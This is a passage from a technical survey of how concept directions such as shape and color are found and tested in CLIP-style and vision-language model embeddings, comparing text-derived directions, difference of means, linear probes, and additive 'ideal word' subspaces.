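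The AUC is the more informative result, since 28 numbers can identify a class even if some of them don't measure the attribute they are named after. A linear layer can only recombine what is in the other model's embeddings, so the attributes must be at least partly readable there. But the layer learned from CLIP which combinations to pick out, so its success doesn't show that the other model would have organized images around those attributes on its own.

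### Scoring invented words

The bouba-kiki effect is an unusual test of directions from words, because "kiki" has no dictionary meaning. Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023), in *Kiki or Bouba?*, built a round-sharp axis from 20 adjectives, ten sharp (such as "spiky", "jagged" and "pointed") and ten round (such as "circular", "plump" and "smooth"). They put each adjective into the phrase "a 3D rendering of a … object", subtracted the sum of the round embeddings from the sum of the sharp ones, and scaled the result to length one.

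They then made 648 invented words. Half used letters that people associate with sharp shapes, as in "kitaki", and half used letters associated with round ones, as in "bodubo". They scored these words in two ways:

- **Directly in CLIP.** They embedded a phrase containing the invented word and projected the text embedding onto the axis.
- **Through generated images.** They gave the phrase to Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, embedded several of the resulting images with CLIP's image encoder, averaged them and projected the average onto the same axis.

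The AUC was 0.77 for the direct scores and 0.74 for the generated images, so a sharp-sounding word outscored a round-sounding one about three times in four. People shown pairs of the generated images matched "kiki" and "bouba" to the right ones 73 percent of the time and other invented words 55 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. A statistical model that accounted for differences between questions and respondents gave higher estimates, 89 and 78 percent. Alper and Averbuch-Elor concluded that the models had learned to associate sounds, as represented by spelling, with shapes.

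In 2024, Verhoef and colleagues reversed the test by showing models their curved and jagged outlines and comparing how well written syllables fitted each one. When they counted only the best-fitting syllable for each of the 17 pairs of figures, CLIP and GPT-4o, a generative vision-language model, tended to choose the expected sounds, but ViLT and BLIP2 did not. CLIP's effect disappeared when the researchers analyzed the probabilities of all the syllables. When asked to combine two syllables into a word, GPT-4o produced "nohmoh" in 25 of 33 trials, 13 times for curved figures and 12 times for jagged ones.

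Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef (2025), in *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models*, repeated the test on two versions of CLIP with ten different prompts and more invented words, including those from the 2023 study. They counted a pair of figures as correct only if both got a suitable label. Ordinary English adjectives succeeded about 80 percent of the time, but the invented words mostly performed at chance. They also placed the two figures side by side and used Grad-CAM, which estimates how much each region of an image contributes to its match with a text. The expected figure did not reliably contribute more than the other, either for "kiki" and "bouba" or for the older pair "takete" and "maluma".

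### Why the results differ

The 2023 test of CLIP compared texts with other texts, so its result could come entirely from patterns in language. The study's round set includes every letter of "round" except the r, and its sharp set includes every letter of "spiky" except the y. The axis may therefore have partly measured spelling, and "kitaki" could score as sharp without any link to a pointed shape.

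A Japanese replication supports this explanation. Kouwenhoven and colleagues report that Iida and Funakura (2024) used the same method on Japanese models and did not find the effect, although Japanese speakers show it strongly. Several Japanese words for plump or puffy things begin with p, which counts as a sharp sound in English, so adjectives from another language can produce a different axis.

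Images from Stable Diffusion don't provide an independent check, because the generator uses the same text encoder. If that encoder places "kitaki" near "spiky", the generator will tend to draw something spiky, and the image encoder will score it as spiky. The result suggests that an axis made from adjectives can separate spiky images from round ones, but it is much weaker evidence about whether CLIP would connect the word "kitaki" with a jagged outline that somebody else drew.

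The later tests may be weak because they used outlines, and CLIP learned mostly from other kinds of images. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the adjectives worked on the same figures. Choosing only the best label could also hide a weak effect. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that a few labels won for nearly every image, and subtracting one label from another would have canceled this general popularity. But Verhoef and colleagues analyzed all the probabilities, allowing for differences between labels, and also found no reliable effect in CLIP. With 17 pairs of figures, a small effect remains possible.

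The result for adjectives is more useful to someone who wants a shape direction, because real words for round and sharp distinguish images that differ only in contour. The result for invented words shows that an axis can separate texts well and still fail on images.

### The assumption that texts and images move in parallel

Using a text-derived direction as a concept direction for images requires more than correct sorting. As Bux and colleagues point out, it rests on the assumption that text and image embeddings move in roughly parallel directions when the same concept changes. For the mean image embeddings of cubes and cones, this means

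μ_cube − μ_cone ≈ k (t_cube − t_cone),  with k > 0

The modality gap is not an obstacle in itself, because a constant displacement cancels in a difference.

Training encourages something weaker. If CLIP sorts the average cube and the average cone correctly, then μ_cube·(t_cube − t_cone) is positive and μ_cone·(t_cube − t_cone) is negative. Subtracting the second from the first gives

(μ_cube − μ_cone)·(t_cube − t_cone) > 0

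so the angle between the two differences is less than 90 degrees, and correct sorting guarantees nothing more. Suppose the text difference were (1, 0) and the image difference (1, 3). The word direction could still sort the two averages correctly, but its cosine with the image direction would be only 0.32. The 80 percent success of the adjectives is therefore compatible with two quite different directions, and finding out how different they are requires measuring the angle.

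If the angle is large, the argument from CLIP's choice between captions still holds, but it supports a narrower claim. The words would fix the direction that matters when someone asks CLIP about cubes and cones by name, but not the direction in which an image embedding moves when a cube turns into a cone.

### Choosing the words

Even when the assumption holds well enough, the result can depend on the wording. When Bux and colleagues replaced bare adjectives with phrases such as "a tall chair", the average correlation between their models' rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.54 for geometric pairs, and from 0.14 to 0.21 for the unrelated pairs used as a baseline. They attribute the increase to the noun that the two phrases share. The noun presumably changes how the text encoder represents the adjective, because subtraction would remove the noun's effect if it only added the same vector to both phrases.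 "Tall" in "a tall chair" and "tall" in "a tall bottle" may therefore give different directions.

A single prompt can give a misleading result. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested invented words with ten prompts, and the words mostly performed at chance overall. But one set of words did better than chance in the Vision Transformer with the prompt "This drawing is …", and another did so in the ResNet with "A picture of a … object". Anyone who had tried only those combinations would have reported a bouba-kiki effect.

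Shape words can be rare or have unwanted associations. "Torus" is rare in everyday captions, while the more familiar "ring" suggests jewelry and "doughnut" suggests food. Averaging the three words' embeddings may help, but only if their unwanted associations differ enough to cancel.

Bux and colleagues left out pairs such as "comfortable" and "uncomfortable" because their text embeddings are nearly identical, which can make the direction between them unreliable. If two unit-length embeddings have a cosine of 0.98, their difference has a length of only 0.2, compared with 1 for a cosine of 0.5. An accidental difference of length 0.1, perhaps from spelling or word frequency, would be half as long as the first difference but only a tenth as long as the second. Scaling every difference to length one then hides the problem. The same rule would exclude "symmetrical" and "asymmetrical" or "regular"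 and "irregular", which are natural pairs for describing shape. Checking the length before scaling takes one line of code and catches the worst cases.

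## The view that images fix the direction

Subtracting the embedding of a rendered cone from the embedding of a cube in the same scene gives a direction that doesn't depend on wording. The two pictures differ only in the shape and its side effects, such as the outline of the shadow, so the difference between their embeddings is the image encoder's response to that change. The response is there whether or not captions mention shape, and the method doesn't assume that a change in shape shifts text and image embeddings in the same direction. The method also works for shapes without names and for models without a text encoder.

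Head tilt is a good test of this argument because captions seldom describe how far up or down a person's head is pointing. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, looked for a single direction in CLIP's image embedding space that orders pictures of heads by tilt. Averaged over three CLIP models, a direction fitted to labeled images had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the true order, where 1 is a perfect match. A search through 100 pairs of opposed prompts gave only 0.62. The comparison is not quite even, because the fitted direction used about 10,000 labeled pictures from the same collection. Still, the image embeddings clearly contained more information about tilt than the prompts recovered.

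Captions can matter indirectly, because the encoder learned which properties to encode by matching images to text. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) counted how many of 1,197 visual concepts, from "flower" to "swirly", each model separated along at least one of the directions examined. Some of the CLIP models were trained on the same photographs with different text. Those trained on titles, or on titles and descriptions, encoded many concepts, but one whose text also included tags encoded barely more than an ordinary ResNet trained on class labels. Part of the difference may come from how Crabbé and colleagues chose the directions, which they derived from each model's text embeddings. If the result holds, though, the training text affects which properties an image-derived direction can capture.

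### Concept activation vectors

The best-known way of getting a direction from example images is older than CLIP. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, wanted to know whether an image classifier relied on concepts such as stripes when it recognized a zebra. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect pictures that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a second set of random pictures. Some of their experiments used only 30 pictures from a search engine.
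2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart.
4. Take the vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing toward the concept's side. This is the concept activation vector, or CAV.

They then calculated, for each zebra picture, whether a small shift along the CAV would raise the network's score for "zebra", and reported the share of pictures for which it would. The equivalent for CLIP is simple because an image's match with a text is an inner product. If we ignore rescaling, shifting an image embedding by a small amount ε along d changes its match with the text embedding t by ε(d·t), which is the same for every image.

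Even a random set of images produces a CAV, so Kim and colleagues trained each one many times, typically 500, against different random pictures, and kept a result only if the scores were consistently above or below one half. This filters out meaningless directions, but not directions that mix several concepts. When they sorted pictures of stripes along a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the photographs used to train it showed suits and ties.

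Random pictures are a poor comparison for synthetic images. A classifier can separate rendered cones from random photographs by detecting the rendering style, so its CAV may have little to do with cones. Kim and colleagues also described relative CAVs, which compare a concept with related ones. To find a direction for stripes, for example, they compared striped textures with dotted and meshed ones. For cones, the natural comparison is the other shapes in the same scenes.

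### One shape against the rest

Comparing one shape with all the others doesn't require a classifier. The direction for shape c is

d_c = (μ_c − μ_rest) / ‖μ_c − μ_rest‖

where μ_rest is the average of the other shapes' means. Some researchers subtract the mean of all the images instead. With n equally common shapes, this gives

μ_c − μ_all = ((n − 1)/n) (μ_c − μ_rest)

so the two versions have the same direction and become identical after scaling. In FactorAtlas, which has eight equally common shapes, the unscaled vectors differ by a factor of 7/8. If cubes made up half of the images, however, subtracting the overall mean would compare cones mainly with cubes.

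The difference μ_c − μ_rest is also the average of the differences between c and each of the other shapes, and it may not match any of them. Suppose cones average (0, 0), cubes (3, 0) and spheres (0, 3). The cone direction then points along (−1, −1), at 45 degrees to both the cube-to-cone and the sphere-to-cone differences. This direction can help identify cones, but cubes and spheres have the same average score on it, so telling them apart requires another direction.

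### When a probe and a difference of means disagree

A linear probe is a classifier trained on embeddings, like the one that produces a CAV. To separate cubes from cones, it learns a weight vector w and a constant b so that σ(w·e + b) is close to 1 when e is the embedding of a cube and close to 0 when e is the embedding of a cone. The vector w is also a direction, but it often differs from the difference of means because it depends partly on how widely the embeddings vary within each class.

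The disagreement is easiest to see with the Fisher discriminant, a probe that has an exact formula:

w = Σ⁻¹ (μ_cube − μ_cone)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix within each class, which records how much the numbers in the embeddings vary and how they vary together. Suppose that embeddings had two numbers, that the difference of means was (2, 2), and that the two numbers varied independently within each class with variances of 1 and 4. Dividing each part of the difference by its variance gives w = (2, 0.5). The cosine between this and the difference of means is

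(2 × 2 + 2 × 0.5) / (√8 × √4.25) = 5/5.83 = 0.86

which is an angle of about 31 degrees. The probe gives less weight to the second number because it is noisier, although both numbers change by the same amount when a cube becomes a cone. If the embeddings in each class follow a normal distribution and the classes are equally common, the probe classifies 87 percent of new images correctly and the difference of means 81 percent.

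Regularization gives a continuous range of directions between the discriminant and the difference of means. It adds a constant λ to both variances before dividing, and a larger λ turns the result further toward the difference of means. In the example, the cosine between the result and the difference of means rises from 0.86 without regularization to 0.92 at λ = 1 and 0.99 at λ = 10. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), a study of language models, treats the discriminant and the difference of means as the two ends of such a family. A researcher who reports "the probe direction" without the regularization strength therefore omits something that affects the answer.

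Small image sets make regularization unavoidable. The set of rendered shapes described earlier has 96 cubes and 96 cones for estimating the direction, but an embedding from CLIP's ViT-B/32 has 512 dimensions. With so few images, the covariance matrix has no inverse, and a probe can usually separate even randomly assigned labels perfectly. The difference of means doesn't use the covariance matrix and has nothing to tune.

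The disagreement can be negligible or considerable, and in one comparison it was largest where the concept was hardest to separate. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared directions from logistic regression, a common type of probe, with differences of means in two language models. For compassion, the average cosines between them were 0.99 and 0.98. For honesty, they were 0.94 in one model and 0.80 in the other, where honest and dishonest examples overlapped more.

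### Writing a concept and reading it

Both directions can be correct, because they answer different questions. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, distinguish the direction that writes a concept into a vector from the one that reads it back out, which they call the encoding and decoding directions. In the simplest case, they model a vector as

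e = αs + βn

where α is the strength of the concept, s is its writing direction, n is the direction of some unrelated influence, and β is the strength of that influence. The reading direction w has to satisfy w·n = 0 and w·s = 1, so that w·e equals α whatever the value of β.

Suppose shape changes only the first number in an embedding, so s = (1, 0), and brighter light raises both numbers equally, so n = (1, 1). An embedding is then (α + β, β), and subtracting the second number from the first recovers α. The reading direction is therefore w = (1, −1), whose cosine with s is 0.71. Shape never changes the second number, so w includes it only to cancel the effect of the light.

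A concept direction, s, is the direction in which an image's embedding moves when the concept changes. In a fully crossed design, where every shape appears under every lighting condition, the difference between the mean embeddings of cubes and cones recovers s. A probe's weights still differ from s because lighting varies within each shape, and the best probe uses the embedding's second coordinate to correct for that variation.

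In the same example, the projection score along s is α + β, so a bright cone can score higher than a dark cube even though s is exactly right. Poor accuracy is therefore not enough to reject a concept direction, because something else may be moving the embeddings partly along the same line.

Multiplying probe weights by the covariance matrix of all the data, with the classes combined, converts them into a writing direction. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies this conversion, which comes from earlier work by Haufe and colleagues, to classifiers trained on brain scans. In the example with variances of 1 and 4, the combined covariance matrix for equally common classes has rows (2, 1) and (1, 5). Multiplying it by the probe's weights, (2, 0.5), gives (4.5, 4.5), which is parallel to the difference of means.

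Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared difference-of-means and probe directions in image classifiers. They added timestamps to pictures of skin lesions, brightened some X-rays of hands, and generated cartoon birds in which they could replace a single part. This let them measure how each picture's activations changed when only the concept changed. Across the layers of one network, the difference of means was closer to these changes, but the probe was better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it. The first result is partly built into the test, because the average change across matched pairs is itself a difference of means. But the test does show that a direction can classify pictures very well and still be far from the direction in which the activations move.

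### Ordering images along one line

A concept that comes in degrees allows a stricter test than sorting images into two groups. Sonthalia and colleagues call an encoder rankable for an attribute if there is a unit vector v such that v·f(x₁) ≥ v·f(x₂) whenever image x₁ has at least as much of the attribute as image x₂, where f(x) is the embedding of image x. Since real encoders rarely satisfy this exactly, they fit v to training images by linear regression and measure the rank correlation on test images. They tested seven encoders, three of them from CLIP, on nine datasets.

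Their comparisons include an untrained encoder, a small nonlinear network, and an encoder retrained for the task. The nonlinear network shows how much more of the order the embedding contains, and the retrained encoder gives a rough upper limit. The table shows rank correlations for some of the attributes, averaged over the seven encoders.

| Attribute | Untrained encoder | Single direction | Nonlinear network | Retrained encoder |
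|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, in the Adience photographs | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Crowd size, in UCF-QNRF | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Decade of the photograph | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Head tilted up or down | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Head turned left or right | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Head leaning toward a shoulder | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.86 |

For the first four attributes, one direction recovers nearly all the order that the nonlinear network finds. This is the best evidence that a visual concept can be read from a single direction. Finding the direction can also take little data. The difference between two embeddings, one from each end of the age range, gave an average correlation of about 0.75 on the Adience photographs.

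The last two attributes, turning and leaning, are clear exceptions. CLIP's ViT-B/32 scored 0.36 for turning and 0.02 for leaning, compared with 0.80 and 0.51 for DINOv2, an encoder trained without text. Sonthalia and colleagues suspect that the training images varied too little in these attributes. Another reason may be that mirroring a photograph reverses a turn or a lean, but not a tilt, and the same caption usually still fits. Training on captions may therefore do little to separate a photograph from its mirror image.

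Directions transferred only partly between datasets. The age direction from Adience had a correlation of 0.68 on UTKFace, another collection of faces, where UTKFace's own direction reached 0.81. The UTKFace direction had a correlation of 0.55 on Adience, where Adience's own direction reached 0.91. The cosine between the two age directions was 0.36, well above what unrelated directions would typically have in so many dimensions but far from a match. However, regression finds a reading direction, and the best way to read age depends on what else varies in the photographs. The two collections could therefore share a writing direction and still produce quite different reading directions.

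A good ranking also doesn't mean that embeddings move in a straight line. They could follow an arc as a face ages, and the scores would still rise in the right order as long as the arc never turned back along v. To test this for shape, someone could render ten shapes that range from a cube to a sphere, each with rounder edges than the last. The ranking would show whether one direction can order the shapes, and the cosines between successive steps from one embedding to the next would show whether the path is straight.

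### Swapping one concept for another

None of these tests intervenes on the model, so they don't show whether it uses the direction. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reports such interventions on a language model's representation of true and false statements. Directions computed as differences of means classified the statements about as well as directions from logistic regression, but intervening along them changed the model's outputs more.

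Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, ran a similar test with images on three generative vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3. In these models, an image encoder turns the picture into a sequence of 256 vectors called tokens, and a language model processes them along with the words of a question. The concept vectors describe hidden states passed to a language model, so the results don't automatically apply to the joint embedding spaces of CLIP and SigLIP.

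The researchers computed vectors for colors and shapes from simple drawings in three ways. The first was a probe that learned which tokens to attend to as well as how to classify them. The second took the probe vectors for all 36 combinations of six colors and six shapes and kept only their ten main dimensions, the number that six colors and six shapes need if their effects add up. The third was the mean for one concept minus the overall mean. To replace concept A with concept B, they changed every image token h to

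h′ = h − (h·v_A) v_A + (h·v_A) v_B

This removes the part of the token that lies along A and adds the same amount along B. For example, it made Qwen describe a red rose as blue. The table gives the percentage of successful replacements.

| Concept and test images | Method | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color in photographs | Probe | 3.7 | 61.1 | 3.7 |
| | Reduced probe | 32.2 | 92.0 | 16.3 |
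| | Difference of means | 84.7 | 88.4 | 95.7 |
| Shape in photographs | Probe | 0.3 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| | Reduced probe | 9.3 | 22.0 | 0.9 |
| | Difference of means | 19.7 | 1.1 | 25.8 |
| Color and shape in drawings | Probe | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| | Reduced probe | 44.2 | 46.8 | 17.9 |
| | Difference of means | 78.1 | 35.9 | 75.3 |

The color probes had classified at least 99.6 percent of test drawings correctly, yet in Qwen and Gemma their vectors almost never changed the reported color. One would expect this if the probes had learned reading directions, which include corrections for other influences. Another result supports this explanation. In Qwen, a simpler probe that averaged all the tokens was less accurate than the original (88 percent against 99.9 percent for combinations of color and shape), but its vectors worked in 54 percent of attempts, compared with none for the original.

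The comparison has two weaknesses. The probes were trained on scenes with several objects, while the means were computed from pictures of one object, so the two differed in their data as well as their method of estimation. The size of each change also depends on h·v_A, so a vector changes the tokens very little when this product is small. Some of the probes' failures may therefore come from changes that were too small, even though the direction was reasonable.

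In photographs, the models' answers about shape were much harder to change than their answers about color. Savietto and colleagues suggest that color looks much the same on a drawing and on a real object, whereas "square" can refer to a drawn outline, a road sign or a roughly square pool. The average also combines very different results for different shapes. In Qwen, the difference of means changed the answer for 86 percent of stars but only 1 percent of squares and circles, which were the most common shapes in the set. Results were better on the drawings, where an attempt succeeded only if the model reported the new combination, such as a blue triangle, stopped reporting the old one, such as a red square, and still recognized a third object. The vectors succeeded in three-quarters of these attempts, which required changing both color and shape, so they must encode shape too, at least in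 the style of image they came from.

### Overlap and errors

If a model relies on these vectors, it should tend to confuse concepts whose vectors point in similar directions. Savietto and colleagues tested this by asking whether a particular object, such as a purple heart, was in a picture of 2 to 40 colored shapes. They grouped the pictures by the highest cosine between the vector for that object and the vector for any other shape in the picture, then calculated the accuracy in each group.

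Accuracy fell as the overlap increased. Across the three models, the correlation between overlap and accuracy was between −0.90 and −0.97 when the object was present, and between −0.69 and −0.88 when the object was absent. These correlations were calculated over groups of pictures, so they overstate how well overlap predicts a single answer. The vectors also form clear clusters according to whether two objects share a color, a shape or neither. A simpler rule, that objects that share a feature are easier to confuse, might predict most of the errors without any vectors.

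A second experiment tested whether distance on the color wheel could explain the models' behavior as well as overlap between the concept vectors could. The models saw several colored squares and chose the one most similar to a target color. The two measures predicted these choices about equally well, but overlap better predicted how strongly a model favored its choice over the alternatives, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.84, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for the color wheel. The vectors thus contain information about the models' behavior that color-wheel distance doesn't. No matching experiment used gradual changes of shape.

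### When the prompt changes the score

In a generative model, the question can influence how the image is represented. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) put the text before the image so that the text could affect the image tokens as they passed through the language model. They used Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, and computed vectors for six colors and six shapes from 1,000 drawings without any text. At each layer, each vector was again the mean for one color or shape minus the mean for all objects.

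They then showed the models drawings with different prompts and measured the projection scores of each object along the vectors for its own color and shape. The prompt "Focus on the shape of each object in the image" raised the scores for shape relative to a neutral description, and the corresponding color prompt raised the scores for color. The shape prompt also lowered the scores for shapes that were not in the picture. Asking what was to the left of a blue square, without telling the models to focus on color or shape, raised the scores for both the color and the shape of the object on the left in the later layers.

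To test whether this affects the answer, Song and colleagues stopped updating the tokens of the object in question from a chosen layer onward. This weakened the model's preference for the right answer over the other object's color or shape. The result is suggestive, but stopping the updates blocks all later changes to those tokens, including changes unrelated to color or shape. In a more specific test, they added a concept vector directly to the tokens. This shifted the preference considerably more when they added the vector to the tokens of the object in question than when they added it to another object's tokens, especially in late layers.

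The findings don't contradict those of Savietto and colleagues, who computed their vectors from image tokens as they entered the language model, before the text could affect them. But the findings do mean that a projection score inside such a model depends on more than the image. A threshold that separates circles from squares without a prompt may be wrong after a question about color. A shape score therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the layer and the prompt.

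The results of Song and colleagues don't show that the prompt changes the direction itself. They kept the vectors fixed and found that the scores along them rose or fell, which could happen if the prompt merely strengthened or weakened the same pattern. A test for a change of direction would recompute the shape vectors under each prompt and measure the cosines between them. CLIP and SigLIP avoid this problem on the image side because their image encoders never receive the text. The same picture of a cone always has the same embedding, and therefore the same score along a given direction, whatever the prompt.

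## The view that a concept needs several dimensions

A projection score orders images along a line. This suits size or age, but shapes have no natural order. If a cube, a cone and a torus lie on one line, one of them must be between the other two, and closer to each of them than they are to each other. Three equally distinct shapes need a plane, and n of them need n − 1 dimensions. People who hold this view therefore measure the concept subspace and treat any single direction as one line through it.

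The argument depends on the shapes being equally distinct. If the aim is only to name them, a line is enough. For example, three shapes can be placed at positions 1, 2 and 3 on a line, with shape j given the score 2jx − j² for an image at position x. For an image at position 2, the shapes score 3, 4 and 3, so the second shape has the highest score. The nearest shape always scores highest, so this works for any number of shapes. Uselis and colleagues used this construction to show that k factors can fit into as few as k dimensions, however many values each factor has. But if every correct label must receive the same high score and every wrong label the same low score, k factors with n values each need 1 + k(n − 1) dimensions. For three factors with ten values each, that is 28 dimensions instead of three.

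A real model could be anywhere between these extremes. A cone may resemble a pyramid more than it resembles a torus, and most differences between shapes might involve only a few properties, such as roundness and elongation. Eight shapes could then need two or three dimensions instead of seven. Finding out how many they need requires a way to estimate the subspace.

### Ideal words

The usual estimate comes from work on text. Trager and colleagues took phrases that combine values of several factors, such as "a blue bike" and "a red house", and looked for one vector per value so that the right vectors add up to the embedding of each phrase. They call these vectors ideal words. If z is the embedding of a combination with values c₁ to cₖ, the approximation is

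z ≈ u₀ + u₁(c₁) + u₂(c₂) + … + uₖ(cₖ)

Here u₀ is the mean over all combinations, and uᵢ(a) is the mean over the combinations in which factor i has value a, minus u₀. When every combination counts equally, these averages give the additive approximation with the smallest total squared error.

FactorAtlas is the set of rendered objects with 8 shapes, 12 hues and 10 patterns, so 30 such vectors and the overall mean would represent 960 combinations. The vector for "cone" points in the same direction as the one-against-the-rest difference described earlier. But a researcher takes the subspace spanned by all eight shape vectors instead of using each one separately. The eight vectors add up to zero, so this subspace has at most seven dimensions.

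An ideal word differs from the embedding of the actual word because it depends on which combinations were averaged. "Green house", for example, can suggest a glass building for plants, which could shift the vector for "green" away from the color. Trager and colleagues allow different weights for different combinations, so a researcher can give such a phrase less weight.

They also proved that, in a model with CLIP's softmax probabilities, text embeddings add up exactly only if the factors are independent given any image. Once we know the image, learning that its caption says "red" must not change the odds that it says "cube" rather than "cone". A picture of a red cube beside a blue cone violates this condition, because a correct caption that says "red" should also say "cube". Pictures of one object avoid that particular problem.

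### How much of an embedding adds up

Uselis and colleagues applied the same averages to image embeddings and measured how well the sums fit:

R² = 1 − Σ ‖z − ẑ‖² / Σ ‖z − u₀‖²

Here ẑ is the additive approximation, and both sums run over all images. A score of 1 means that the embeddings are exactly additive, which is called linear factorization. A score of 0 means that the approximation does no better than the overall mean.

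A small example shows what the score misses. Let s be +1 for a cube and −1 for a cone, let t be +1 for red and −1 for blue, and let the embedding be z = (s, t, st). The third number depends on both shape and color, since it is +1 for red cubes and blue cones and −1 for blue cubes and red cones. The red cube is (1, 1, 1) and the blue cube is (1, −1, −1), so the cubes average (1, 0, 0). Similarly, the red objects average (0, 1, 0). The additive approximation is therefore (s, t, 0). It leaves out one of the three units of squared length in every embedding, so R² = 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67.

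Real embeddings also contain a lot of information unrelated to the chosen factors, which would lower R² even if the factors combined additively. Uselis and colleagues therefore train linear probes for the factor values and keep only the part of each embedding that lies in the probe span, the subspace spanned by the probes' weight vectors. This projection can also remove effects of combinations. In the example, probes trained on all four combinations need only the first two numbers, so the projection would delete the third and raise R² from 0.67 to 1. The projected score measures the additivity of the part of the embedding that the probes use, not of the whole embedding.

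After projecting the embeddings, the researchers whiten them, rescaling them so that they vary equally along every principal component. Without this step, one strong factor can hide a complete failure to capture another. In one of their invented examples, two-dimensional embeddings contained no information about the second factor, yet R² was 0.991 because the first factor produced nearly all the variation. Whitening reduced R² to 0.564.

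A whitened R² is the average of the R² values for the separate dimensions. A score of 0.5 could therefore mean that every dimension fits moderately well, or that half fit perfectly and the other half not at all.

### Why the parts might have to add up

Additive embeddings would help a model recognize combinations it has never seen. If the embedding of a blue cone is a blue part plus a cone part, a classifier that learned about cones in other colors should recognize the blue cone too. Uselis and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a model can generalize this way only if its embeddings are additive.

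The theorem covers k factors with two values each and one fixed embedding for every combination. Gradient descent on the logistic loss trains a linear classifier for each factor on some of the combinations. The training set can be any 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half of them, or one combination together with the k others that differ from it in a single factor. The theorem assumes that the classifiers label every combination correctly, including those missing from training, and give the same probabilities whichever permitted set they were trained on. Under these assumptions, each embedding must be an exact sum of one vector per factor, and the vector that changes one factor must be at right angles to the vectors that change the others.

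The proof is easiest to follow for shape, with training sets that contain a single cube and several cones, or the reverse:

1. When a flat boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent on this loss approaches the boundary with the widest margin. The classifier's weight vector then points along the shortest line between the classes, where each class includes all the weighted averages of its members.

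2. A cube that is the only one in its training set must lie exactly on the margin, where the score is +1. The classifier is the same for every permitted training set, and any cube can be the only one in some set. Every cube therefore scores +1, and every cone scores −1 for the same reason, whatever its color or size.

3. The point on the cone side nearest to the single cube is some weighted average of the cones. Comparing this training set with one in which the roles are reversed shows that all the weight must fall on the cube's partner, the cone that matches it in every other respect. Turning a cone into its matching cube therefore always adds the same vector, which is a multiple of the shape classifier's weights.

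4. Changing the color leaves the shape score at +1 or −1. The vector that changes color therefore has no component along the shape weights, and the vectors for the two factors are at right angles.

The embedding z = (s, t, st) isn't additive, so it must violate one of the assumptions. Suppose the training set contains the red cube (1, 1, 1), the blue cube (1, −1, −1) and the red cone (−1, 1, −1). The classifier with the widest margin has weights (2, −1, 1) and a threshold of −1. Both cubes score 2 and the red cone scores −4. The blue cone (−1, −1, 1), which isn't in the training set, scores 0. This is above the threshold, so the classifier labels it a cube.

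If the third number were 0.5st, R² would be 0.89 and the classifier would label the blue cone correctly. But leaving a different combination out of training would still shift the classifier's boundary and change its probabilities. Correct labels alone therefore don't require exact sums. Uselis and colleagues constructed embeddings that linear classifiers can label perfectly even though their R² is only 0.32. The theorem also assumes that the probabilities stay exactly the same across training sets, which the researchers describe as an idealization.

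The other assumptions also separate the theorem from real models. It covers only factors with two values, and the researchers tested the natural extension to more values but didn't prove it. It keeps the encoder fixed and retrains only the classifiers, whereas CLIP learns its encoder once, from a single collection of images and captions. It also doesn't restrict how one factor's values are arranged. Eight shapes could lie on a line or spread over seven dimensions, as long as those dimensions were at right angles to the ones for color. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect a separate subspace for shape, but doesn't predict how many dimensions it has.

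### Additive structure in trained models

Uselis and colleagues looked for this structure in several versions of CLIP, in SigLIP and SigLIP 2, and in three generations of DINO, whose encoders learn without text. The models had between about 22 million and 3.6 billion parameters. The images came from the crossed sets dSprites (flat drawings), MPI3D (photographed objects) and PUG-Animal (rendered animals).

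R² was roughly 0.4 to 0.6 in trained models and 0.12 to 0.42 in an untrained network. Each trained model scored higher than the untrained one on the same images, so training adds some additive structure. But much of what the probes use isn't additive, and on the image set where the untrained network reached 0.42, training can have added at most about 0.2. The scores also rose when the probes learned from a larger share of the combinations, so the ranking of the models is more informative than the exact values.

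These scores provide little information about shape in particular, because whitening gives every dimension equal weight and shape can account for only a few dimensions in two of the three sets. The table gives the maximum number of dimensions the averages can span around the overall mean.

| Image set | Factor closest to shape | Values | Dimensions for that factor | Dimensions for all factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
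| dSprites | Shape | 3 | 2 | 43 |
| MPI3D | Object shape | 6 | 5 | 33 |
| PUG-Animal | Animal | 68 | 67 | 134 |

So a model could have almost no additive structure for shape on dSprites and still have a typical overall score. Computing R² separately for the shape subspace would avoid this problem.

Models with a higher R² also recognized unseen combinations more accurately. This held when the probes learned from between 0.1 and 99.9 percent of the combinations, although the trend flattened on dSprites and MPI3D once most models were close to perfect. The theory predicts this connection, but the same probes determine both the accuracy and the subspace in which the researchers compute R², so poor probes could lower both measures. The researchers found the same trend on PUG-Animal when they used text embeddings instead of trained probes.

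### Separate subspaces for separate factors

Uselis and colleagues tested for right angles by computing the absolute cosines between the centered vectors for different factor values. For two values of different factors, such as a shape and a color, the average was about 0.09 to 0.12 in trained models, or angles of 83 to 85 degrees, and 0.32 in an untrained network. For two values of the same factor, the average in trained models was about 0.53 to 0.55. The factors therefore have nearly separate subspaces, and much of the separation seems to come from training.

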